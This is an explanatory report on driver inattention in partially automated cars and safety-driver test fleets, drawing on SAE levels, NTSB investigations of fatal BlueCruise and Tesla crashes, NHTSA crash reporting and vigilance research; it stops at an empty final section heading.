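# Driver inattention in partially automated cars: crash evidence from consumer Level 2 vehicles and from test fleets with safety drivers

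## Levels of driving automation and who must watch the road

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are two well-known versions. Companies developing robotaxis and other more highly automated vehicles also put a person, called a safety driver, in the driver's seat during road tests to step in when the unfinished software makes a mistake. Both kinds of vehicle drive competently most of the time and rely on a person as backup, and crashes of both kinds of vehicle have killed people after the driver stopped paying attention.

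The first fatal crash of a car with driving automation switched on happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can recommend changes but not order them, has investigated many crashes since. Its April 2026 overview page, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, covers both owners' cars and developers' test vehicles.

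How closely a person must watch the road depends on how much of the driving the system does. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the six levels usually used to describe this, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation that works wherever an ordinary driver could go). Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter for crashes involving an inattentive supervisor.

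### Who steers, who watches, who responds

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver does everything else. The system detects some things, such as lane lines and the car ahead, but SAE International notes that it cannot recognise or respond to some events. The driver therefore has to watch for all such events and act without waiting for an alert, because a system that fails to detect a stopped truck will not warn about it.

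At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, including watching the road. When it reaches the limit of those conditions, or when part of it fails, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. While the system drives, the person must stay receptive to such a request, which is a weaker duty than monitoring. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which people can hear without having watched it. The person must also react to obvious mechanical trouble, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side.

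*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a Level 3 lane-keeping system built to a 2020 United Nations regulation. In the regulation's original form, the car could drive itself within its lane at up to 60 km/h. If it approached a road it could not handle, it had to demand a takeover early enough for an attentive driver to resume safely. If the driver ignored the demand, the car had to stop or perform a similar low-risk manoeuvre. The system also had to check that the driver was in the seat, belted and available, using signs such as blinking, eye closure and head movement. A British consultation document proposed giving an inattentive driver 15 seconds to regain attention before the car stopped itself. A Level 3 driver may therefore look away from the road but must stay awake and in the driver's seat.

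A Level 4 system drives within its set conditions and, if something goes wrong, brings the car to a safe stop without human help. While it is on, everyone on board is a passenger and need not be ready to take over. For example, if a Level 4 motorway system reaches the end of the motorway and the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car parks itself somewhere safe.

| Vehicle | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Responds when something goes wrong |
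| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2, owner's car | System | Driver | Driver, often with no warning |
| Level 3, customer's car | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, after a request |
| Level 4, in service | System | System | System |
| Level 3 or 4 prototype with a safety driver | System | System and safety driver | Safety driver, often with no warning |

The "set conditions" are formally called the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker designed the system. The standard's examples include a system for slow freeway traffic in fair weather and a vehicle that stays on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Level 3 and Level 4 systems must detect the limits of these conditions and prevent operation outside them. The standard has no such requirement for Level 2, where the driver judges whether it is appropriate to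 switch the system on. A driver can therefore use a Level 2 system on a road the maker did not design it for, unless the maker has blocked such use.

### Why a Level 4 prototype still depends on a person

A test car may be labeled "Level 4" even though a safety driver has to supervise it constantly. SAE International states that manufacturers assign the level according to the product they intend to build, and that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. Under the SAE standard, a Level 4 design therefore stays Level 4 on a test vehicle, and it is incorrect to reclassify it as Level 2 because a test driver is supervising.

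The California Department of Motor Vehicles' April 2026 rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, take the same approach. A car still counts as an autonomous test vehicle when a person monitors it and takes over when necessary. The rules require that person to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the surroundings, supervise the system and be able to take over immediately. A company must generally log 50,000 miles this way, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before it may apply to test a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat.

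The levels of driving automation are a sensible way to classify products but a misleading guide to what the person in the seat is doing. A safety driver in a Level 4 prototype has to watch the road, cannot count on a warning and must act at once, which is nearly the same job as a Level 2 owner's. Studies of inattention should therefore sort crashes by what the person in the seat had to do before considering the level.

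The same reasoning explains why a Level 3 customer may look away from the road while a Level 3 test driver must keep watching it. The customer relies on the manufacturer's assurance that the system will recognise situations it cannot handle and ask the driver to take over in time. With a prototype, engineers are still finding out whether it will do either. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, it will not ask the driver to take over. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) accordingly covers test drivers for Levels 3, 4 and 5 together. The standard calls any system at those levels an automated driving system (ADS).

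Level 3 customers are rare in the United States. According to the NTSB, consumer cars there offered only driver assistance and partial automation as of April 2026, so an American owner who looks away for long with the automation on is normally neglecting a duty to watch the road. The owner may not realise this. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites guidance from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver.

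### The owner and the safety driver

Safety drivers and owners of Level 2 cars have nearly the same task, but safety drivers do it as a job and must meet stricter requirements. Under California's rules, a safety driver must be an employee, contractor or designee of the company, and must have held a licence for three years with an almost clean record. A conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years disqualifies a candidate. The owner of a Level 2 car needs only a driving licence.

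Training differs even more. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary industry guide, lays out a training sequence for test drivers of Level 4 and Level 5 prototypes. Recruits start in a classroom, then practise ordinary and evasive driving on a closed course. After learning each sensor's weaknesses, they return to the closed course, where instructors inject faults into the system so that recruits experience failures and practise taking over. Recruits must pass written and practical tests before driving on public roads under supervision. By contrast, Mukherjee and colleagues describe owners as supervising a complex and often opaque system with no formal training in how to supervise it.

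The employer also sets rules inside the car. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends banning the driver from using personal phones, eating, smoking and wearing headphones, and limiting conversation to the safe running of the vehicle. It also recommends a second crew member during early testing and monitoring of the driver, with real-time warnings or periodic review of recordings. An owner is subject to traffic law and any checks the carmaker has built in.

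In some respects, safety drivers' hours and routes may make it harder for them than for owners to stay attentive. A safety driver may supervise for most of a working day, on a route or in an area that the company has chosen and may have the car cover repeatedly. The consortium suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving as a baseline. It says that no definitive research exists on shift limits for test drivers, and points instead to limits in other jobs, such as 11 hours at the wheel for truck drivers carrying cargo. California holds test drivers of heavy trucks to the existing limits on truckers' hours, but its test-driver rules set no equivalent for cars. Owners drive wherever they need to go, and many of their trips are short, but nobody requires them to stop for a rest on a long one.

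Safety drivers and owners also differ in what they believe about the system. Safety drivers know that it is unfinished. The consortium recommends that managers brief the crew before a trip on software changes and known limitations, and that safety drivers expect failure. An owner has bought a finished product, sometimes with a name like Autopilot that overstates what it can do. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study of 26 safety drivers who braked or steered in anticipation of errors, took over early and relied on colleagues' tips about how the system behaves. Supervising a visibly faulty system may keep a person busier than supervising a polished one.

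That advantage shrinks as the software improves. The consortium warns that as failures become rarer, test drivers must stay vigilant for longer stretches. The NTSB has found that safety drivers can also develop automation complacency, the habit of checking a system less because it has usually worked. The guide also poorly describes what early test fleets did, since it appeared in November 2019, about twenty months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. No federal rule requires companies to manage the risks of testing on public roads, so a safety driver's preparation still varies by employer and state.

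### Forms of inattention

Drivers can watch the road without looking at it continuously. SAE International points out that competent drivers check the scene repeatedly while they read signs, tune the radio or adjust the heating. Drivers are inattentive when they check too rarely for the traffic, or when they look at the road but take nothing in.

Safety researchers commonly divide distraction into visual, manual and cognitive kinds, and writing a text message involves all three. Visual distraction takes the driver's eyes off the road. In a fatal crash in San Antonio, Texas, the NTSB found that a Ford driver using BlueCruise was distracted by the car's infotainment system and failed to respond to a stationary vehicle ahead. Manual distraction occupies the hands, as when a driver unwraps a sandwich. Hands-free systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but a driver holding a sandwich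 will still be slower to grab the wheel than one with empty hands. Cognitive distraction takes the driver's mind off driving, even if the eyes stay on the road, as in an argument over a hands-free phone.

Mind-wandering resembles cognitive distraction but needs no outside trigger, as when a driver on a quiet motorway starts planning the weekend and stops noticing brake lights. Sleepiness is a decline in alertness, as in a safety driver whose eyelids droop near the end of a night shift. Impairment is a loss of ability caused by alcohol, drugs or illness. In a second fatal BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia, the NTSB found that the driver failed to respond to stationary vehicles because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably from a phone.

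Drivers also become inattentive for different reasons. In a study of 103 Tesla users that Mukherjee and colleagues cite, drivers reported that the car's check for hands on the wheel was easy to get around, and some knowingly used the system against its instructions. Others used it in unsafe settings because they were inexperienced or did not understand its limits. Some drivers know the rules and intend to watch the road, but their attention drifts anyway. The NTSB's chair has said in a speech that she uses adaptive cruise control in her own car but avoids lane-centering, because "I will get distracted."

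The distinction affects what might help. A phone ban backed by dismissal gives a safety driver a strong reason to leave the phone alone, but does little for one whose thoughts wander after three quiet hours. Official language often fails to separate the two. SAE International counts over-reliance caused by complacency as a type of misuse, although a complacent driver may never have decided to break a rule. The Philadelphia finding also lists overreliance and misuse together, which seems fair in that case because somebody who drinks, drives and probably picks up a phone has made several choices, and may also have trusted the car more than a sober driver would.

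## What crash records reveal about a driver's attention

Investigators use records to judge whether a driver was paying attention before a crash, but most of those records exist for other reasons. Airbag electronics store a few seconds of speed and braking data, phone companies keep lists of calls, and carmakers collect driving data to evaluate their software. Only a camera pointed at the driver records where the driver looked, and it cannot show what the driver noticed. The two Fords in the fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 carried most of these recorders, and the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists what each recorder captured and missed.

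### Event data recorders

An event data recorder usually sits in the module that fires the airbags. A sudden change in acceleration triggers it to save data from the seconds before impact. The recorders in both Fords saved five seconds of data, logging speed and pedal positions five times a second and steering angle ten times a second. In each case the data showed a nearly steady speed, no braking and no evasive steering. The data also showed that automatic emergency braking was on but had not activated the brakes.

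Recorders in the struck vehicles can also help. In Philadelphia, data from the Hyundai's recorder confirmed that it had been standing still for at least five seconds when the Ford hit it. The Toyota parked in front of the Hyundai saved no data, probably because its ignition was off. The Honda in San Antonio, built in 1999, was too old for investigators to download its data.

An ordinary event data recorder captures how the driver used the controls, but not where the driver was looking. U.S. rules don't require it to record whether the automation was on. They set a standard for recorders but don't require carmakers to install them, although the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 99.5% of 2021-model passenger vehicles can record event data. In December 2024 NHTSA lengthened the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from two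 samples a second to ten. The amendment added no data on automation, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped its plan to consider adding some.

The NTSB has asked for automation data since 2017, after the Williston crash. In 2026 it asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to record whether the system was available, whether it was on or had blocked an attempt to switch it on, what alerts the driver received and which components had faults.

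European rules already go further. The European Union has required event data recorders in new passenger-car models since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, the recorders must store the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system, such as emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering. An investigator could work out from those entries whether a Level 2 system was steering and controlling speed, although the rules do not name partial automation. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on in the Ford crashes.

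### Cameras facing the driver

Each Ford had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's eyes and head. Its module saved five readings a second, from five seconds before the crash to one second after, and sorted each reading into a zone such as the windshield, the central screen or the instrument panel. Most crash investigations lack such direct evidence of gaze. Ford needed a special tool from the camera's supplier to read the data.

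The module saves data only while BlueCruise is on, and only if the airbag module, hard braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking triggers it. Investigators therefore have no comparable record of how the same person looks around when driving by hand. The five-second recording can show that a driver looked at the central screen just before impact, but not whether the driver had been doing so for ten minutes.

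A gaze reading can also be wrong about what the driver was looking at. In the Philadelphia crash, the module recorded the driver as looking at the windshield throughout, although she was probably looking at a phone held above the steering wheel. Investigators suspected this because the one photograph the module saved, taken two seconds before impact, showed a dark object in her hand. A single photograph can be ambiguous, though. The one from San Antonio showed the driver with one eye apparently closed and the other half open, which could mean sleepiness or a blink. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

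Continuous cabin video avoids some of these problems because a reviewer can see a phone, a drooping head or a driver repeatedly looking down, though even good video can miss mind-wandering. Before the Tempe crash, an inward-facing camera filmed Uber's safety driver looking down. An employer can require its test drivers to be filmed, but an owner's car may keep very little. The Fords saved one picture each.

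### Data sent to the carmaker

Many cars also send data to the manufacturer wirelessly, which is called telematics. These records can cover much more of a trip than those stored by the modules in the car. One of several such programs at Ford logged speed, BlueCruise status and driver alerts once a second on approved highways. Its log for the San Antonio crash ended five and a half minutes before impact, and it recorded nothing from the Philadelphia trip.

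A second Ford program covered a limited number of randomly chosen cars and sent a record whenever the status of the driver monitoring system changed. Both crashed cars happened to be in it. Its records began about 25 minutes before the San Antonio crash and about 16 minutes before the Philadelphia crash, and they showed that each driver had received an alert for looking away in the last half-minute before impact. However, the program logged only whether the driver's eyes were on or off the road, not where else the driver was looking. The records also did not show whether an alert came after five seconds of looking away or after eight.

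Those alerts are some of the best evidence of inattention in either case, because they go back further than the five seconds that the camera module saved. If Ford's random selection had missed these two cars, investigators would not have known about the alerts.

### Phone records and interviews

Phone companies' records show when a customer called or texted, but not other uses of the phone. The San Antonio driver's records showed no calls or texts in the three hours before the crash. Police body-camera footage then revealed that he had a second phone, which used an internet calling service owned by Google. The NTSB sent several subpoena requests but had received no data by the time it published its report.

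The Philadelphia driver's phone records showed a five-second outgoing call nine minutes before the crash and several brief incoming calls in the hour before it. Investigators could not tell whether she was driving or parked when she made the outgoing call. The records would not show whether she was reading a news feed or using a messaging app, and nobody managed to examine the phone. A call log that shows no calls at the time of a crash is therefore weak evidence that the driver was not using the phone.

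Blood tests can reveal impairment, but they are not routine everywhere. Texas does not automatically require them after a fatal crash. An officer checked the San Antonio driver at the scene and found no signs of intoxication.

In interviews, drivers can explain what no sensor records, such as where they were going or why they were looking at a screen. The San Antonio driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station, which fits the camera's record of his glances at the central screen. But drivers misremember and have reason to protect themselves. About two weeks later, according to notes by Ford's staff, he said he "was definitely paying attention to the road", but accepted that he might have glanced at the screen. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph, but the car had recorded 72. Neither driver gave the NTSB an interview.

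### Inferring inattention from a missing response

Most crashes leave no gaze data, so investigators usually infer inattention from the driver's failure to react. They establish where the hazard would have come into view, then use the car's speed to calculate the hazard-visible time, which is how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. Then they check whether the driver braked or steered, and when. If a stopped truck was in plain view for ten seconds and the driver never braked, the driver was almost certainly not paying attention to the road.

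NHTSA used this method in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, drawing on the cars' video, event data recorders and other logs. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency concluded that many of the drivers had not been sufficiently engaged in driving, a conclusion that did not require knowing where each driver was looking.

The inference that a driver was inattentive is strong when the hazard was visible for a long time, but it weakens quickly as that time shrinks. If the hazard was visible for only two seconds, even an attentive driver might manage only to reduce the force of the impact. Brake data also do little to identify the cause, because they look the same whether a driver who never braked was texting, asleep, drunk or ill, or saw the hazard and trusted the car to stop.

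Investigators also need to know whether anything blocked the driver's view. In Philadelphia, the sight line was at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at the Ford's speed. But a car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the Ford reached them. If it swerved late, it would have hidden them until just before the crash. The BlueCruise module tracked the vehicle ahead but kept only two seconds of data before the crash, and the NTSB could not determine when the car swerved. In San Antonio, the same type of module saved no data. Ford suggested that the module had lost electrical power, but the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash, and nobody found out why the data was missing.

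### The crash in Katy, Texas

A car's data can also contradict a driver's explanation of a crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car was on autopilot, but the NTSB probe said the driver had pressed the accelerator 100%, according to Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says* (2026).

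The local news site Covering Katy reported that Tesla published a different account four days after the crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a post by a Tesla executive, Ashok Elluswamy, saying that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. He said the car reached 73 mph and the driver was still pressing the pedal after the impact.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, confirmed from data recovered from the car that the driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. This Tesla Level 2 system can also change lanes and obey traffic signals. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where the car should have turned right.

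So the driver had switched the automation on, as he said, but it was not controlling the car's speed, contrary to what he suggested. Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, wrote that the findings support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash. Prosecutors had already charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July.

The pedal data do not show why he pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake, had a medical problem or pressed it on purpose. Police noted that he was not drunk. The NTSB has published nothing about where he was looking and has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is too early to count Katy as a case of a driver who stopped watching the road. The crash is a better example of why a driver's story should be checked against the car's data, preferably by an investigator with no stake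 in the result. Later evidence supported Tesla's early account, but Tesla had an obvious interest in publishing it.

### What companies must report

Investigators examine very few crashes as closely as these. For the rest, the main national source is the reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021, the order has required them to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or ADS. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

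The order covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts. The 30-second rule keeps a crash in the records even if the driver grabbed the wheel or the system switched off at the last moment. It should also include a crash like Katy, where the driver overrode the system. The order, like the SAE standard, counts a supervised prototype as an ADS.

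What a company must report then depends on the type of system and the result of the crash.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | ADS, including prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
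| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Only property damage, expected to be $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report if the ADS vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object |

Since the 2025 amendment, a tow-away alone no longer requires a report for a Level 2 car. The NTSB still lists tow-aways among the Level 2 criteria, but the amended order limits them to ADS. An owner's car that hits a barrier and is towed away, with no airbag deployment and nobody taken to hospital, therefore no longer appears in the data. The number of Level 2 reports could fall for that reason alone. The amendment also extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, including all deaths, from one day to five.

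A minor scrape can require a report if it involves a test car but not if it involves an owner's car, so the raw totals for the two groups don't show which crashes more often.

The order is also a poor source on attention. The fields it names include the vehicle's identity, whether the automation was on, the damage, the most severe injury alleged, the vehicle's movement before the crash and what data are available. None records whether the driver was watching the road. A company can describe the driver's behaviour in the free-text narrative, but can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential.

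The reports reveal little about attention, even in NHTSA's own analysis. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents the agency's coding of 1,493 ADS crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Analysts could identify the type of crash, whether a safety driver was present and whether the ADS was on at impact, but their categories included no measure of attention.

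A crash narrative sometimes gives a hint about whether the safety driver was watching. In one crash that Espeland quotes, the operator evidently was, because he or she took over and reversed away from a vehicle that was backing toward the test car before the two touched. Inferring inattention is much harder. If the ADS was still on at impact, the safety driver may have been looking away, or another car may have hit the test car from behind and left the driver nothing useful to do. Crashes with a safety driver present and the ADS on also fell from 57% of reported light-vehicle ADS crashes in 2021 to 6% in the first half of 2025, as companies ran more cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

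NHTSA follows up only a small minority of crash reports with a closer investigation. Fortune (2026) counted 46 special crash investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance and self-driving technology in a decade, including the one into the Katy crash. The agency has also reviewed hundreds of other Tesla crashes in less depth.

### Why Tesla files most of the reports

Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB's review of the database. The next two carmakers filed 99 and 60. Eight others filed between 10 and 31 each, and nine filed fewer than 10. Ford filed 35 by the NTSB's count of archived reports, although NHTSA's website showed 31.

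These figures don't establish that Teslas crash far more often with the automation on, because the order requires a company to report only the crashes it hears about. A company's total therefore depends on how well it detects crashes as well as on how many occur. Suppose one carmaker's systems are involved in 100 reportable crashes and it learns of 80, while another's are involved in 200 and it learns of 10. The first will file eight times as many reports despite having half as many crashes.

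Tesla learns of its crashes mainly from data its cars send wirelessly. About 74% of all Level 2 crash reports came from wireless data, and Tesla filed 95% of those wireless reports. Based on these rounded figures, the other carmakers together filed roughly 430 reports and learned of only about a quarter of those crashes wirelessly. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned in its Autopilot investigation relied mainly on customers filing claims after a crash.

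Ford's telematics programs did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed, so they could not reliably identify a reportable crash. The company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people, a month later, when the NTSB called. The NTSB had heard about that crash from a state police officer, and without the officer's inquiry it might never have reached the database.

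Fleet size, differences between the systems, and how much people use them may also explain part of Tesla's lead. But Level 2 systems are no longer unusual in other makes. An industry study cited by the NTSB found lane-centring on 54% of 2023-model vehicles from nine large carmakers, excluding Tesla. Cars with lane-centring also have adaptive cruise control. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not show the full extent of Level 2 crashes. It asked NHTSA to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their manufacturers automatically of any crash that meets the reporting criteria.

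Even Tesla does not detect every crash involving its cars. According to NHTSA, Tesla receives wireless data largely for crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the part of the hood that protects pedestrians, and only if the car has a mobile signal and a working antenna. Airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to police. Many of the others are too minor to report under NHTSA's order, but a crash can send someone to hospital without setting off an airbag. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot on that Tesla's telematics had not picked up.

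The database also gives a biased picture of attention because it includes only crashes, and better detection would not fix this. An owner who looks away for eight seconds on an empty road leaves no report, and neither does one who looks up just in time to brake. The reports can help investigators find crashes in which inattention mattered, but they cannot show how often drivers stop watching the road or how often they do so without crashing.

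## Why people stop watching automation that usually works

Researchers have studied inattention that does not end in a crash by putting cameras in ordinary cars and staging failures on test tracks. Psychologists had already studied people monitoring machines for decades. This combined research suggests several causes, which can affect the same driver. Drivers become less alert when they monitor a system for a long time, and if it is reliable, they also come to see checking it as wasted effort. Many owners overestimate the system from the start. Some drivers look straight at a hazard and do nothing because they expect the car to handle it.

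### Fading alertness

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the founding experiments on sustained attention in the 1940s, after radar operators on long patrols had missed submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and had to report the rare times it jumped double the usual distance. After the first half-hour they missed noticeably more of the jumps, a drop in detection that psychologists now call the vigilance decrement.

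A Level 2 driver on a quiet motorway also watches for something that rarely happens. Traffic is more varied than a dial, but the driver has less to do than in an ordinary car, and people put less effort into undemanding tasks. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019), a Virginia Tech study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, describes a series of experiments in which drivers with more automation had a lower workload but reacted 1 to 1.5 seconds later when the automation unexpectedly failed. At 70 mph, a car travels about 100 to 150 feet in that time.

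Monotony can also make drivers sleepy. Dunn and colleagues analysed video of 120 people who borrowed Level 2 cars for four weeks. They saw signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of the samples in which the car was both steering and controlling its speed, a higher share than in the samples with less automation. A second group, who drove their own cars, had only four drowsy trips, too few to compare.

Drivers may pay less attention to their surroundings without feeling any less busy. In *From Driver to Supervisor*, Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023) had 30 people drive a prototype vehicle on a test track, both manually and with automation. The researchers played occasional unexpected sounds and measured the brain's response about 0.3 seconds later. The response was weaker in Level 2 driving than in manual driving, although participants rated their mental load about the same. Several earlier studies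 had found a stronger response in automated driving.

The meaning of the weaker response is disputed. Drivers may have paid less attention to their surroundings, or supervising the car may have left them with less attention to spare. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* tends to favour the second explanation. Drivers in the experiment responded to a simple repeated signal, a standard test of workload, and the results suggested that workload rose under Level 2 automation. The foundation concluded that drivers may pay more attention to the road with the system on. Neither test measured whether a driver would notice a stopped lorry in time.

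### Complacency and overestimation

Alertness can fade even in a person who distrusts the machine, but complacency comes from seeing the machine work well. This complacency reinforces itself, because a driver who starts to check less often usually has uneventful trips and takes them as evidence that less checking was fine.

The psychologists Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated the effect in 1993 with a simulated flying task. Participants controlled an aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes failed to correct a fault. Those whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four-fifths for those whose automation alternated between more and less reliable periods. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught most of the failures. Complacency therefore depends partly on what else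 competes for a person's attention, such as a driver's phone.

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must step in when something goes wrong. But the operator has had little practice and may not have been following events.

A driver can overestimate what the system can do even before the first trip. In an owners' survey that Dunn and colleagues cite, more than three-quarters of people with blind-spot monitoring misunderstood what it did or were unsure of its limits. A third of those with automatic emergency braking did not realise that dirt or snow could block its sensors. Both systems are simpler than Level 2 automation, which gives owners more to misunderstand.

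Experience corrects a driver's false beliefs about automation only if the system makes mistakes that the driver can see and survive. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly behind hundreds of moving cars has learned little about how it responds to a stationary one. In contrast, the 103 Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) had seen plenty of errors. They described switching the automation off when they expected it to fail, when it steered erratically, or on roads they thought it could not handle. Most had access to a test version of Full Self-Driving, which sometimes ran red lights. The researchers recruited them through Tesla forums and similar online communities, and 91% were men, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common such caution is among owners.

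### Eyes on the hazard

*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews evidence that people can miss an object at the centre of their gaze while their mind is elsewhere. This also happens in ordinary driving, as when a driver looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it.

Drivers of automated cars can also see a hazard but fail to act because they expect the car to brake or steer. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), by Trent Victor and colleagues, reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After half an hour of highly reliable automation, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. The researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and reminders kept their eyes on the road. Even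 so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

A later analysis of those 76 drivers found that only people with high trust in the system crashed. Some never put their hands on the wheel. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined how 54 of the drivers behaved earlier in the drive, before the object appeared. Those who later crashed tended to look at the road too little or to fix their gaze narrowly on its centre, and they were slow to look up after a reminder.

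The participants may have assumed that the experimenters would keep them safe, which would make them slower to act than on a public road. They had also used the car for only half an hour, whereas an owner may have built up trust over years of trouble-free driving. Still, the experiments show that a driver whose eyes stay on the road may be waiting for the car to act.

### What cameras recorded on public roads

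Studies of everyday driving usually measure glances away from the road and activities such as texting or eating, and many count glances longer than two seconds. Research cited by Dunn and colleagues found that the risk of a crash or near-crash doubled when drivers' eyes were off the road for more than two seconds in total.

Gaspar and Carney (2019) had ten people commute in a Tesla Model S for a week on a busy interstate, using Autopilot as much as they were comfortable with. Drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. Their longest glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) covers 290 moments when drivers switched Autopilot off in non-emergency highway driving. Before switching it off, drivers made fewer driving-related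 glances, such as mirror checks. Their most frequent off-road glances were down or towards the central screen, and 22% of those lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not make up for this with longer looks at the road.

These figures may understate how much drivers look away in the middle of a trip, because a driver about to take over has a reason to look up. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, found that immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, the share of glances down and towards the central screen rose above 18% and hands-free driving also increased. A vigilance decrement takes time to develop, so the more likely explanation is that these owners had formed a habit of leaving part of their job to the car when it took over the steering.

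The Virginia Tech study shows how much results can vary between groups of drivers. Dunn and colleagues compared short video samples from people driving their own cars with samples from the 120 people who drove borrowed cars.

| | Owners, automation off | Owners, automation on | Borrowers, automation off | Borrowers, automation on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samples with an activity other than driving | 47% | 58% | 69% | 60% |
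| Time with eyes off the road ahead | 13.0% | 20.3% | 18.1% | 16.8% |
| Off-road glances longer than two seconds | 0.2% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 minutes* | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

*For this row, "on" includes driving with only speed control or only lane-keeping active.

With the automation on, drivers who owned their cars looked away more and did more tasks unrelated to driving. Those who borrowed them did fewer such tasks, and the small difference in how much they looked away could be due to chance. Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers pass through phases. At first they test the unfamiliar system and don't fully trust it. Then they adapt to it and may come to trust it too much. Once they are experienced, they may become drowsy or inattentive.

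That explanation is plausible, but the study did not follow the same people from one phase to the next. The researchers also sampled the two groups differently. They matched each sample of an owner driving with the automation on to one of the same owner driving with it off, at a similar speed and time of day. They did not do this for borrowers, who may have switched the automation on in different conditions. Some of the owners' cars only nudged the car back from the lane line, which falls short of Level 2.

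The crash and near-crash rates did not follow the attention figures. Borrowers looked away no more with automation on than with it off, but they had a significantly higher rate of crashes and near-crashes with it on. Owners' rates with and without automation were statistically indistinguishable. The borrowers' result rests on only 54 events, nearly all near-crashes, which is too few to show that automation made driving more dangerous. The mismatch is also a reason not to treat glances as a direct measure of risk.

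*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* reports that 19 drivers looked away more and were more likely to browse on their phones when driving automation was on. These drivers came from the same Virginia project as the owners, so the result is not independent confirmation.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

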